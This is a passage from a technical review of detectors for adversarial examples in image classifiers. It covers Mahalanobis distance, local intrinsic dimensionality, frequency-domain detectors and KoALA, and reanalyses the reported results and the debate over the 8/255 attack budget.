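All classes share one covariance matrix, so it can be estimated from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images rather than the 5,000 in each class. The larger sample helps because a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries.

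Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all the classes have the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. The term f(x)ᵀS⁻¹f(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving a logit that is linear in the features. A softmax classifier is therefore consistent with Gaussian features but doesn't imply them, since other distributions can produce the same probabilities. As further support, the paper reports that labelling each image by its nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax output.

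Because the cancelled term is missing, softmax probabilities only compare the classes with one another, so one class can have a high probability even when the input is far from all of them. A distance can add information about how far away the input is.

### An example with two features

Consider a layer with two features that usually rise and fall together. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If an image's features differ from the class mean by (a, b), the formula becomes

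D = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

Let class A have its mean at (0, 0). The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at an ordinary distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from that mean, but D is 0.4/0.36 ≈ 1.1 for (1, 1) and 3.6/0.36 = 10 for (1, −1). In two dimensions, clean images have an average D of 2 from their own class mean, so (1, 1) is unremarkable. D is much larger for (1, −1) because one feature is above its mean while the other is below, which rarely happens in clean images.

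If we add a class B with its mean at (4, 4), the two points have distances of 10 and about 27.8 from B, so A is still the nearest class for both and their scores don't change. But if an attack moved the features of a class A image to exactly (4, 4), D would be zero, the least suspicious score possible.

PCA gives the same scores. The features have a variance of 1.8 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). Both vectors have a squared length of 2, and dividing that by the variances gives 1.1 and 10. In general, D is the sum of the squared PCA coefficients, each divided by its variance. This division is the same whitening that Hendrycks and Gimpel applied to pixels, here applied to a hidden layer.

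### The input adjustment and the layer weights

Before computing the score, the detector changes the image slightly:

x̂ = x − η × sign(gradient of D with respect to the image).

This resembles an FGSM step but moves the image closer to the nearest class. Lee and colleagues found that it can separate normal and abnormal inputs more clearly. They chose its size η from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

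The detector then repeats the calculation at several layers, each with its own means and covariance, and combines the results in a weighted sum, α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … . Logistic regression sets the weights α using examples of normal and abnormal inputs, so a layer that doesn't help tell them apart gets a weight near zero.

Lee and colleagues tested both steps by giving a CIFAR-10 network images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. At a false positive rate of 5%, the basic score detected 54.5% of the SVHN images. The input adjustment alone raised this to 92.3%, the layer weights alone to 91.5%, and both together to 96.4%. The basic score looks much better when measured by AUROC, which rose only from 0.939 to 0.991 with both steps.

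The Mahalanobis detector learns its means and covariances from clean images. When it is set up to catch attacks, it also learns its weights and η from attacked images. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) lists it among the detectors that rely on adversarial examples for training.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented the main alternative to Lee and colleagues' detector. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If data points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid by eight. The growth rate therefore gives the number of dimensions.

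To estimate it, the detector measures the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k from an input to its *k* nearest clean images in a hidden layer, in increasing order, and computes

LID = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / r_k) over the *k* neighbours].

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.592 and LID is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.080 and LID is 12.5. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate many dimensions, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

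LID depends only on the ratios of the distances, so, unlike a density score, it doesn't change when all of them double. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a normal point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

They argue that clean images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image off its surface. The image's neighbours may then come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

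The detector computes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) after every operation in the network (26 values for the CIFAR-10 network) and combines the values with logistic regression. The neighbours used to compute LID come from a random batch of only 100 clean images. As a control, the negative examples include images with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation.

Ma and colleagues tested LID on CIFAR-10 against two versions of the basic iterative method. Its AUROC was 0.825 when the attack stopped at the first wrong label and 0.998 when the attack ran for a fixed 50 steps. The stopping rule, which papers often don't mention, can therefore change a detector's score greatly. LID's AUROC was 0.824 on FGSM and 0.989 on the C&W attack. When the detector was trained only on FGSM, its AUROC was still 0.916 on the 50-step attack and 0.933 on C&W.

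These results depend on the attack's settings. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the same networks and trained a separate detector for each setting of the C&W attack. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 89% at the default setting but 40% to 43% at three of the other four. A detector trained on all five settings caught less than 45% of the attacks at each setting.

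A later version, multiLID, keeps the logarithm for each neighbour separate instead of averaging. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) explains that averaging mixes information from near and distant neighbours. With ten neighbours and eight layers, multiLID gives the detector 80 numbers instead of the eight from LID.

### Lee and colleagues' results

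Lee and colleagues compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN, using two image classifiers, a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet. They used 10% of the test images to fit the detectors and the rest to evaluate them. They trained some detectors on the attack they would face and others only on FGSM. The table shows the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

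| Attack | LID, same attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | LID, FGSM only | Mahalanobis, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| C&W | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect on the iterative L-infinity attack, even without training on it. It did worse on the minimum-distance attacks, DeepFool and C&W, especially on DeepFool when it had trained only on FGSM. On the DenseNet, the FGSM-trained detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on the iterative attack, 0.834 on DeepFool and 0.880 on C&W. Training on the same attack used in the test did not improve the DenseNet results for DeepFool or C&W, so a lack of suitable training examples does not explain the weaker detection on that network.

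The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of C&W images the method caught at a 5% false positive rate. This appears to be a mistake, because the results section gives 95.8% as the AUROC for the same experiment.

The iterative attack was also large. Its average L-infinity change on the ResNet was 0.26, but the paper doesn't give the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, this would be about 66 grey levels. If the network standardised its inputs with a standard deviation of about 0.25, the change would be about 17 grey levels, still about twice the usual budget of 8 (8/255). The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence about attacks of one or two grey levels.

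DeepFool had an even higher average L-infinity size, 0.36, but was harder to detect, so L-infinity size alone doesn't explain which attacks were easy to detect. DeepFool minimises the L2 length, so it can change a few pixels heavily and leave most others almost untouched.

LID did much worse on C&W in Lee and colleagues' test than in Ma and colleagues' own, with an AUROC of 0.822 instead of 0.989. The difference in classifiers may be the main reason. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 12 layers and an accuracy of 84.56%, while Lee and colleagues' ResNet had an accuracy of 93.67%. A detector's score on one network may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

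The Mahalanobis detector remains a common baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) ranks it second for most attacks on CIFAR-10, behind the paper's own method. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) reports that a newer detector based on the same distance did worse than the original against C&W and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues' own detector-aware attack on LID nearly always failed, but Lu and colleagues note that later work evaded LID. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that later work also evaded the Mahalanobis detector.

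### Why the Mahalanobis score works

The assumption of a shared Gaussian shape is false for real networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the length of the feature vector varies much more, both within and between classes, than the assumption allows, which makes the score worse at detecting OOD images. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the method works so well anyway.

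They applied PCA to the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. A simple classifier using only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512. A classifier using the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, so those components contain little information about the class. Clean images vary little along them, but FGSM images vary noticeably more. Because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, even small movements along these components raise the score.

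If this explanation is right, the detector shouldn't need the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore measured the distance to a single mean for all training images. They also tried this score using only the components from the tenth onwards. The table shows the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet for detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

| Version of the score | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | C&W |
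|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 0.996 | 0.914 | 0.959 |
| One mean for all classes | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.958 |
| One mean, tenth component onwards | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.953 |

Removing the class information made almost no difference. It mattered more in a few other cases, most of all for DeepFool on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.735. Even so, the results suggest that the detector responds largely to activity that clean images rarely produce, and less to how well an image fits its predicted class. The PCA detector similarly responded to the border pixels of MNIST digits.

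Some distance detectors use a separate network instead of the attacked classifier. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. As an attack's budget grows, CLIP's features for the attacked images drift in a consistent direction, so a simple detector can measure how close an image's features are to the end of that path. At 8/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this detector had an AUROC of 0.939 on FGSM and 0.892 on PGD, but only 0.663 on C&W and 0.668 on DeepFool.

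Lee and colleagues saw roughly this pattern, although CLIP was not involved in the classifier's mistake. Attacks can partly transfer from one network to another, so CLIP may have made some of the same error. A simpler explanation is that CLIP's features respond to the faint noise that L-infinity attacks spread over the whole image.

### Sixteen out-of-distribution detectors against PGD

Researchers have since developed many other OOD detectors, usually testing them on natural images from other datasets. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 of them on adversarial examples instead. All 16 work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

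The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD that can change one patch of the image by any amount. FGSM and ordinary PGD could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. PGD fooled the classifiers on at least 99.88% of images, so failed attacks can't explain poor detection of PGD.

The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors. The maximum probability score flags images for which the classifier's highest softmax probability is low, and the energy score flags images with small logits. The nearest-neighbour score measures ordinary distance to training images in the feature space. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class.

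| Detector | PGD, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | PGD, ImageNet | FGSM, ImageNet | DeepFool, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |

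The ImageNet columns are for a 50-layer ResNet. The paper also reports results for a 200-class version of ImageNet and for a second ImageNet classifier, but those two sets of figures are identical, probably because of a copying error.

Against PGD attacks, five of the 16 detectors had an AUROC above 0.5 on CIFAR-10, two on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet. Only the two Mahalanobis detectors were above 0.5 on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%, the standard version still missed 47.8% of PGD images and the relative version missed 49.0%.

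Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues attribute the relative success of the Mahalanobis detectors to their use of the covariance, which agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi's analysis. They say the detectors generally failed because an adversarial example is a slightly changed member of the training distribution, not an image of something new. In their view, current detectors can handle natural shifts or attacks, but rarely both.

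That explanation is incomplete, because it would predict AUROCs near 0.5. On ImageNet, nine of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.01 on PGD, so they almost always rated the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones. The classifier's confidence is a likely cause. Many of these detectors treat large logits or high probabilities as signs of a familiar image, and PGD often leaves the classifier very confident in the wrong label. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, and the maximum probability score was the best of the 16 detectors on DeepFool images from CIFAR-10.

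Ma and colleagues had seen the same reversal with a dropout detector like the one in the previous section. Its AUROC on the 50-step iterative attack was 0.973 when it was trained on that attack, but 0.027 when it was trained on FGSM. Training on FGSM images had led the detector to treat uncertain predictions as a sign of an adversarial example, but the 50-step attack produced predictions that were more stable than those for clean images.

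The energy score's AUROC of 0.001 for PGD on ImageNet means that reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.999. But the reversed score would have been worse than guessing on FGSM and DeepFool, and would have missed the unfamiliar images that the detector was built to catch.

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.9995 on PGD but only 0.529 on FGSM, the lowest FGSM score of all 16 detectors. The size of the change can't explain this gap, because FGSM had the same budget and moves nearly every pixel by the full amount, so its changes are at least as large as PGD's. The detector must have responded to what PGD's additional steps did to the features. Lee and colleagues' version detected FGSM almost perfectly, probably because their FGSM attack was much larger and the detector had learned its layer weights from FGSM images.

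### Whether attacked images are far from clean ones

Distance detectors assume that an attack moves an image away from clean data in the feature space. Findings in two papers seem to contradict this. *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019) reports that examples made by FGSM and iterative attacks have features close to those of the class the network wrongly predicts. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) argues that ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training data, and that attacks move images towards it.

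*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect this. It attributes adversarial examples to patterns that predict the class in natural images but that people can't interpret and small changes can disrupt. If an attack adds such patterns from the wrong class, the resulting features may look normal for that class.

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) found that iterative attacks shift an image's features much further than random noise does, and unusually far in the direction that favours the wrong class over the right one. But the shifted features can still end up among those of clean images from another class, so a large shift doesn't necessarily put the attacked image far from clean data.

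Both kinds of finding can be true of the same image. For example, a layer might have two features, a useful one that separates the classes and a useless one that doesn't. The class means are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and within each class the useful feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the useless one has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attack moves an image from the first class to (10, 0.5). Its ordinary distance from the second class's mean is now only 0.5, which is closer than most clean members of that class. But its Mahalanobis score is 0.5²/0.1², or 25, compared with an average of 2 for clean images.

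This image looks typical of the wrong class by ordinary distance, which fits the finding that most C&W images on CIFAR-10 had a higher density than their originals. The Mahalanobis score detects it from the useless feature. The amount of disturbance to such features depends on both the attack and the network. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector placed nearly every PGD image further from the training data than the clean images, while DeepFool images were generally no further than clean images.

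## Detection in the frequency domain at different budgets

A detector can find an L-infinity attack without looking inside the network. The attack spreads faint noise over the whole picture, and the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, can reveal that noise. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector based on this idea. Lorenz and colleagues then used this detector to argue that the standard benchmark budget of 8/255 is too large, because attacks of that size are so easy to detect.

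### How an attack changes the spectrum

The Fourier transform turns a row of N pixels into N complex numbers, one for each frequency k:

F(k) = Σ xₘ e^(−2πikm/N), summed over the pixels m = 0, …, N − 1.

The magnitude |F(k)| measures how strongly the row varies at frequency k, and the phase gives the position of the peaks. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes, and the highest corresponds to values that alternate from one pixel to the next. For an image, the transform runs over both rows and columns. A CIFAR-10 image yields 1,024 magnitudes per colour channel, or 3,072 in all.

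A smooth row of four pixels, (0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.52), has magnitudes of 2.08, 0.04 and 0 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. An attack that alternately raises and lowers the pixels by 0.03 changes the row to (0.53, 0.49, 0.57, 0.49), with magnitudes of 2.08, 0.04 and 0.12. The highest frequency was absent before the attack and is now stronger than the row's variation at frequency 1.

Real attacks alternate less regularly, but the sign step has a similar effect. Two neighbouring pixels with gradients just above and just below zero move in opposite directions by the full step. If the signs were independent from pixel to pixel, a change of ±ε in a 32 by 32 channel would have a typical magnitude of 32ε at every frequency, which is 1.0 for ε = 8/255 and 0.13 for ε = 1/255.

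Photographs have large magnitudes at low frequencies and small ones at high frequencies, so the trace of an attack shows up mainly at high frequencies. On average, the squared magnitudes of the clean image and the perturbation add. If a clean image has a magnitude of 0.5 at some high frequency, an attack at 8/255 raises it to about 1.12, while one at 1/255 raises it to only 0.516. At a low frequency with a magnitude of 50, even the larger attack makes no visible difference.

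*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) reports a check that the pattern of the change matters and not just its size. The detector divides the energy in an image's pixel-to-pixel differences by the image's overall energy. On a photograph of peppers attacked at 16/255, FGSM raised this ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same maximum change left the ratio within 1% of its clean value. PGD had less effect than FGSM because it does not push every pixel to the limit. These results compare a single image with its own clean version, which a detector would not have, and a clean photograph of grass may well have a higher ratio than the attacked peppers.

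Researchers disagree about which frequencies attacks change most. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector that uses Fourier and other measurements, starts from the view that attacks amplify high frequencies. *DE-FIVE* (2026), which screens for malicious image prompts, cites earlier work in which attacks weakened high frequencies. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) places the changes made by standard attacks in the medium frequency bands.

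Harder and colleagues also described the trace as mid-frequency, but their results may show that it is high-frequency. They divided the 32 frequency positions of CIFAR-10 images into four bands and trained a detector on each. Against the basic iterative method, the detectors' AUROCs were 0.538, 0.980, 0.985 and 0.590, and Harder and colleagues took the last band to be the highest frequencies. However, their formula numbers the frequencies from 0 to 31, and in that order the highest is number 16, with those above it mirroring those below. If the bands follow the formula, the two middle bands hold the highest frequencies and the two outer bands the lowest, which would explain why the two middle scores are close to each other, as are the two outer scores.

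### The detector at 8/255

The detector of Harder and colleagues is a logistic regression trained to tell clean images from attacked ones by their Fourier magnitudes. On a CIFAR-10 network attacked at a budget of 0.03, its AUROC was 0.979 for PGD, 0.609 for DeepFool and 0.561 for C&W. Using phases instead gave an AUROC of 0.516 for PGD, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. A second version applies the Fourier transform to feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs.

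Lorenz and colleagues kept the magnitudes and added a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. They attacked a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on clean images, although the architecture is common among the robust models on RobustBench. The six attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and C&W. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet shrunk to three sizes, and CelebA-HQ, also at three sizes, whose celebrity portraits the network sorted by hair colour.

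They drew 1,500 samples for each attack. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, an earlier workshop paper by Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), split the same number 80:20 between training and testing. The same split here would leave 300 attacked test images, which is consistent with the later paper's miss rates, most of which are multiples of a third of a percentage point.

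The paper reports F1 scores and miss rates but no false positive rates. These can be worked out. With TP attacked images caught, FN missed and FP clean images flagged,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The image-based random forest detected every PGD image on CIFAR-10 and had an F1 of 95.24%. With 300 PGD images and 300 clean ones, 600 / (600 + FP) = 0.9524, so there were 30 false positives (FP), which is 10% of the clean images. The same calculation gives the last column for the other attacks.

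| Attack on CIFAR-10 | F1 | Attacked images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.7% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 95.5% | 0% | 9.3% |
| PGD | 95.2% | 0% | 10.0% |
| AutoAttack | 96.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| DeepFool | 49.5% | 53.3% | 42.0% |
| C&W | 53.8% | 42.7% | 56.0% |

The detector performed close to chance on DeepFool and C&W. It flagged 57.3% of C&W images, but also 56.0% of clean ones. The basic iterative method has no random start and was about as easy to detect as PGD, so the initial random noise can't be the main reason PGD is detectable.

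A false positive rate of 10% is high for a detector the paper treats as a practical defence. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct. Logistic regression flagged slightly fewer clean images (7.7%) but missed 8.7% of PGD images.

Lorenz and colleagues' main measure, the attack's success rate times the detector's miss rate, ignores false alarms. A detector that flags every image therefore gets zero, the best possible score. Logistic regression came close to flagging every image on 32-pixel ImageNet. It missed only 0.3% of DeepFool images, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged 99.7% of the clean images. The paper reports the measure as a missing value in that case.

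### Smaller budgets

AutoAttack may be easy to detect only because 8/255 is a larger budget than it needs. Lorenz and colleagues therefore repeated the AutoAttack tests at four smaller budgets. The table shows the results for the image-based random forest on CIFAR-10. The AUROCs come from Lorenz's doctoral dissertation, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, which reports the same miss rates as the paper. The share of clean images flagged follows from the F1 scores, as before.

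| Budget | Attack success | Attacked images missed | Clean images flagged | AUROC | Success × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 7.7% | 0.994 | 0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 0.966 | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% | 28.0% | 0.901 | 9.8% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% | 38.0% | 0.751 | 14.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 41.3% | 52.7% | 0.542 | 9.6% |

(The paper prints several numbers in the bottom row in the wrong order. The order here is the one in which the success rate times the miss rate gives the printed product.)

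Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 doubles the detector's false alarms without making the attack less successful. The miss rate barely changes, so the paper's main measure hardly reflects this increase. As the budget shrinks further, the number of attacks that change the label undetected peaks at 1/255, then falls at 0.5/255 because most attacks of that size fail to change the label.

On 32-pixel ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, attacks can succeed at much smaller budgets. At 1/255, AutoAttack still succeeded on 99.7% of images, and the image-based forest missed 49.0% of the adversarial images while flagging 51.7% of clean ones. A forest trained on the network's feature maps could still detect the attack, missing 6.3% of adversarial images and flagging 16.3% of clean ones.

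These results only partly support the paper's claim that other attacks beat AutoAttack under detection even at AutoAttack's best budget. The claim holds by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, where 53.3% of DeepFool attacks and 42.7% of C&W attacks succeeded undetected, against AutoAttack's maximum of 14.9%. On 64-pixel ImageNet with the image-based forest, AutoAttack at 1/255 reached 54.6%, ahead of DeepFool at 48.3% and C&W at 46.0%. These ImageNet differences mean little, because random guessing would miss about half of any attack.

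Each of these detectors was trained and tested at the same budget. In the dissertation, Lorenz also trained an image-based forest at 8/255 and tested it at 1/255, where it missed 89% of the attacks instead of 26%. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.751 to 0.675. Much of the increase in missed attacks therefore came from the threshold, which suited strong traces and was too high for faint ones. A forest trained at 1/255 and tested at 8/255 missed 93%. This is surprising, because the trace is stronger at 8/255 and Metzen and colleagues had found that their detector worked reasonably well on attacks larger than those it was trained on.

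### Larger images

At a fixed budget of 8/255, the image-based random forest detected PGD more easily as image size increased, but DeepFool did not become easier to detect.

| Dataset | Width in pixels | PGD images missed | Clean images flagged in the PGD test | DeepFool images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 32 | 11.7% | 36.0% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet | 64 | 4.3% | 36.0% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet | 128 | 2.7% | 17.0% | 51.7% |
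| CelebA-HQ | 32 | 30.7% | 31.7% | 52.0% |
| CelebA-HQ | 64 | 4.7% | 12.7% | 55.0% |
| CelebA-HQ | 128 | 0% | 3.7% | 46.7% |

A larger picture gives the detector more frequency magnitudes to examine. It also varies less from pixel to pixel than a shrunken copy, because the same edges spread over more pixels. Both differences make the adversarial noise easier to detect. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to practical image sizes.

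A fixed budget makes a stronger attack on larger images, because an attacker with more pixels to change needs to change each one less. On CelebA-HQ, AutoAttack at half a grey level succeeded on 10.9% of images at 32 pixels, 28.1% at 64 and 62.0% at 128. A fairer comparison uses the smallest budget tested at each size for which at least 98% of attacks succeed. Those budgets are 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255, and the dissertation's AUROCs for the image-based forest at them are 0.574, 0.513 and 0.492. The detector therefore does only slightly better than chance at 32 pixels and no better than chance at 128. The finding that attacks are easier to detect on larger images holds when the attacker's budget stays at 8/255.

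### Why DeepFool and C&W escape

PGD's objective does not penalize larger perturbations within the budget, and the Foolbox version used in these tests keeps iterating after the label has changed, whereas DeepFool and C&W stop near the decision boundary.

The difference in length is enough to explain most of the gap. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L2 length of 0.169 for C&W changes on CIFAR-10. If such a change were spread evenly over the frequencies, each would have a typical magnitude of about 0.1, compared with 1.0 for a full sign change at 8/255. A sign change of 0.8 grey levels would also give about 0.1, and the image-based forest was already failing on AutoAttack at that budget.

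AutoAttack's components allow a comparison between fixed-budget attacks and FAB, a minimum-distance attack. In the dissertation's tests on CIFAR-10, the image-based AUROC was 0.999 for the cross-entropy version of APGD, 0.868 for Square Attack and 0.734 for FAB. Square Attack has a fixed budget like APGD, but it changes whole patches at a time, which probably puts less of the change into high frequencies. On ImageNet, the AUROC for FAB was 0.502.

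An attack that leaves only a weak trace in the image can be easier to detect in the network's feature maps. Harder and colleagues tested feature maps from successive layers, and the AUROC for DeepFool rose from 0.621 at the start of the network to 0.948 at the end. Lorenz and colleagues' feature-map forest missed 47.0% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10, possibly because of the layers they chose. The dissertation reports that a detector using the last layer of a more accurate network missed 7.3% of DeepFool images and 2.3% of C&W images. On 32-pixel ImageNet, using the last layer didn't help, and the detector still missed about half of the images from each attack. The contrast between easily detected PGD and undetectable DeepFool therefore holds for detectors that use only the image, but depends on the layer and the dataset for detectors that use feature maps.

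### The dispute over 8/255

Lorenz and colleagues argue that, in practice, a simple detector would stop AutoAttack from succeeding at 8/255 almost entirely, and that such strong benchmarks might hold back useful defences. The dissertation contains the stronger claim that "this common benchmark configuration should be abandoned".

RobustBench, however, is designed to measure robust accuracy, not stealth. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. They use budgets from the literature, which were chosen so that the true label should stay the same. The definition doesn't depend on whether a second program could recognise the changed image. A classifier that calls a slightly noisy truck an airplane has made a mistake, even if a detector notices the noise. Before Lorenz and colleagues' paper, Croce and colleagues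 had already described robustness to small changes as "necessary but not sufficient". They also listed uses for it outside security, such as transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret.

The right budget also depends on the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues' experiments used an undefended network, which AutoAttack fooled on every image at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in 2021 had 92.23% accuracy on clean images and 66.56% at 8/255. Accuracy can only rise as the budget shrinks, so at 1/255 the leading models would all score close to their clean accuracy and the ranking would mean much less. On ImageNet, RobustBench already uses the smaller budget of 4/255.

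Attacks on robust classifiers are no harder to detect. Lorenz also tested an adversarially trained model from RobustBench, on which AutoAttack succeeded for 27.4% of images, and the image-based forest had an AUROC of 0.979. Attacks at 8/255 therefore leave an obvious trace for both kinds of network, which is a good reason not to rank detectors at that budget. Classifiers can still be ranked there, because the benchmark doesn't measure whether attacks can be detected.

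The claim about preventing attacks in practice is weaker still, because it leaves out the false alarms and relies on results from fixed attacks. Harder and colleagues left detector-aware attacks as an open question, and Corbino expects that an attacker could bring the energy ratio close to its clean value by accepting a lower success rate or using a larger budget. In any case, *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

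### KoALA at 2/255

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 at small budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Its detector, which doesn't use frequencies, replaces the classifier's final layer with two separate ways of choosing a class and raises an alarm when they disagree.

Both compare the image's features p, scaled to be positive and sum to 1, with a stored average c for each class. The first uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of cᵢ ln(cᵢ/pᵢ). The second counts the features for which |cᵢ − pᵢ| exceeds a set fraction of the average difference. Li and Shoukry call this count an L0 distance and set the fraction to 0.75.

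Suppose an image has features (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Class A has the average (0.28, 0.22, 0.28, 0.22) and class B has (0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25). The KL divergence is 0.007 for A and 0.096 for B, so the first method chooses A. All four features differ from A by the same amount, so the second method counts all four. Only two differ from B, so it chooses B. Because the two choices differ, the detector raises an alarm. The idea is that an attack with limited strength can make many small changes to the features or a few large ones, and would struggle to mislead both measures at once.

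The two measures constantly disagree on an ordinary network, so Li and Shoukry first fine-tune it using only clean images. An extended version, KoALA⁺, adds a third measure of similarity and features that encode the class. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 at 2/255.

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD detected | FGSM detected | C&W detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL and L0 | 85.0% | 64.3% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
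| KoALA⁺ | 87.0% | 71.3% | 73.5% | 68.8% |

The rates are similar across the three attacks, unlike those of the Fourier detector. They are also far below the precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.97 in the paper's abstract. Recall normally means the true positive rate, but here it also counts an attacked image as detected if the detector does not flag it and its label is still correct. This is a fair way to score a whole system, since a correct label does no harm, but failed attacks inflate it as a measure of detection.

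The effect on clean images is hard to determine. Accuracy falls from 95.2% for the original network to 87.0% with KoALA⁺, which means that KoALA⁺ flags or mislabels about 13% of clean images. The precision and recall in the abstract imply only about 4%. For the simpler version, the paper gives clean accuracies of 94.8%, 85.0% and 74.5% in different places, apparently for the same set-up.

Li and Shoukry also prove that detection is certain when the averages of the true class and the wrong class are far enough apart in at least one feature, given some assumptions about the size of the attack. At 2/255, 3,345 of the 5,000 test images met this condition, and the simpler version handled the clean and attacked versions of all of them correctly. Among the other 1,655, it caught only 42% of the attacked images, even by the generous count. The first group had no false alarms partly because the theorem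 assumes that both measures choose the right class on the clean image. A user also cannot tell which group a new image belongs to, because the condition depends on the image's true class.

The attacks look weak. The undefended ResNet-18 kept 45.5% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 32.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, whereas AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced the accuracy of Lorenz and colleagues' undefended network to zero. Many of KoALA's positives may therefore have been failed attacks. Running the attacks for more steps and scoring only the successful ones would show whether the 71% detection rate for PGD holds.

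## What a detector's claimed success implies about classification

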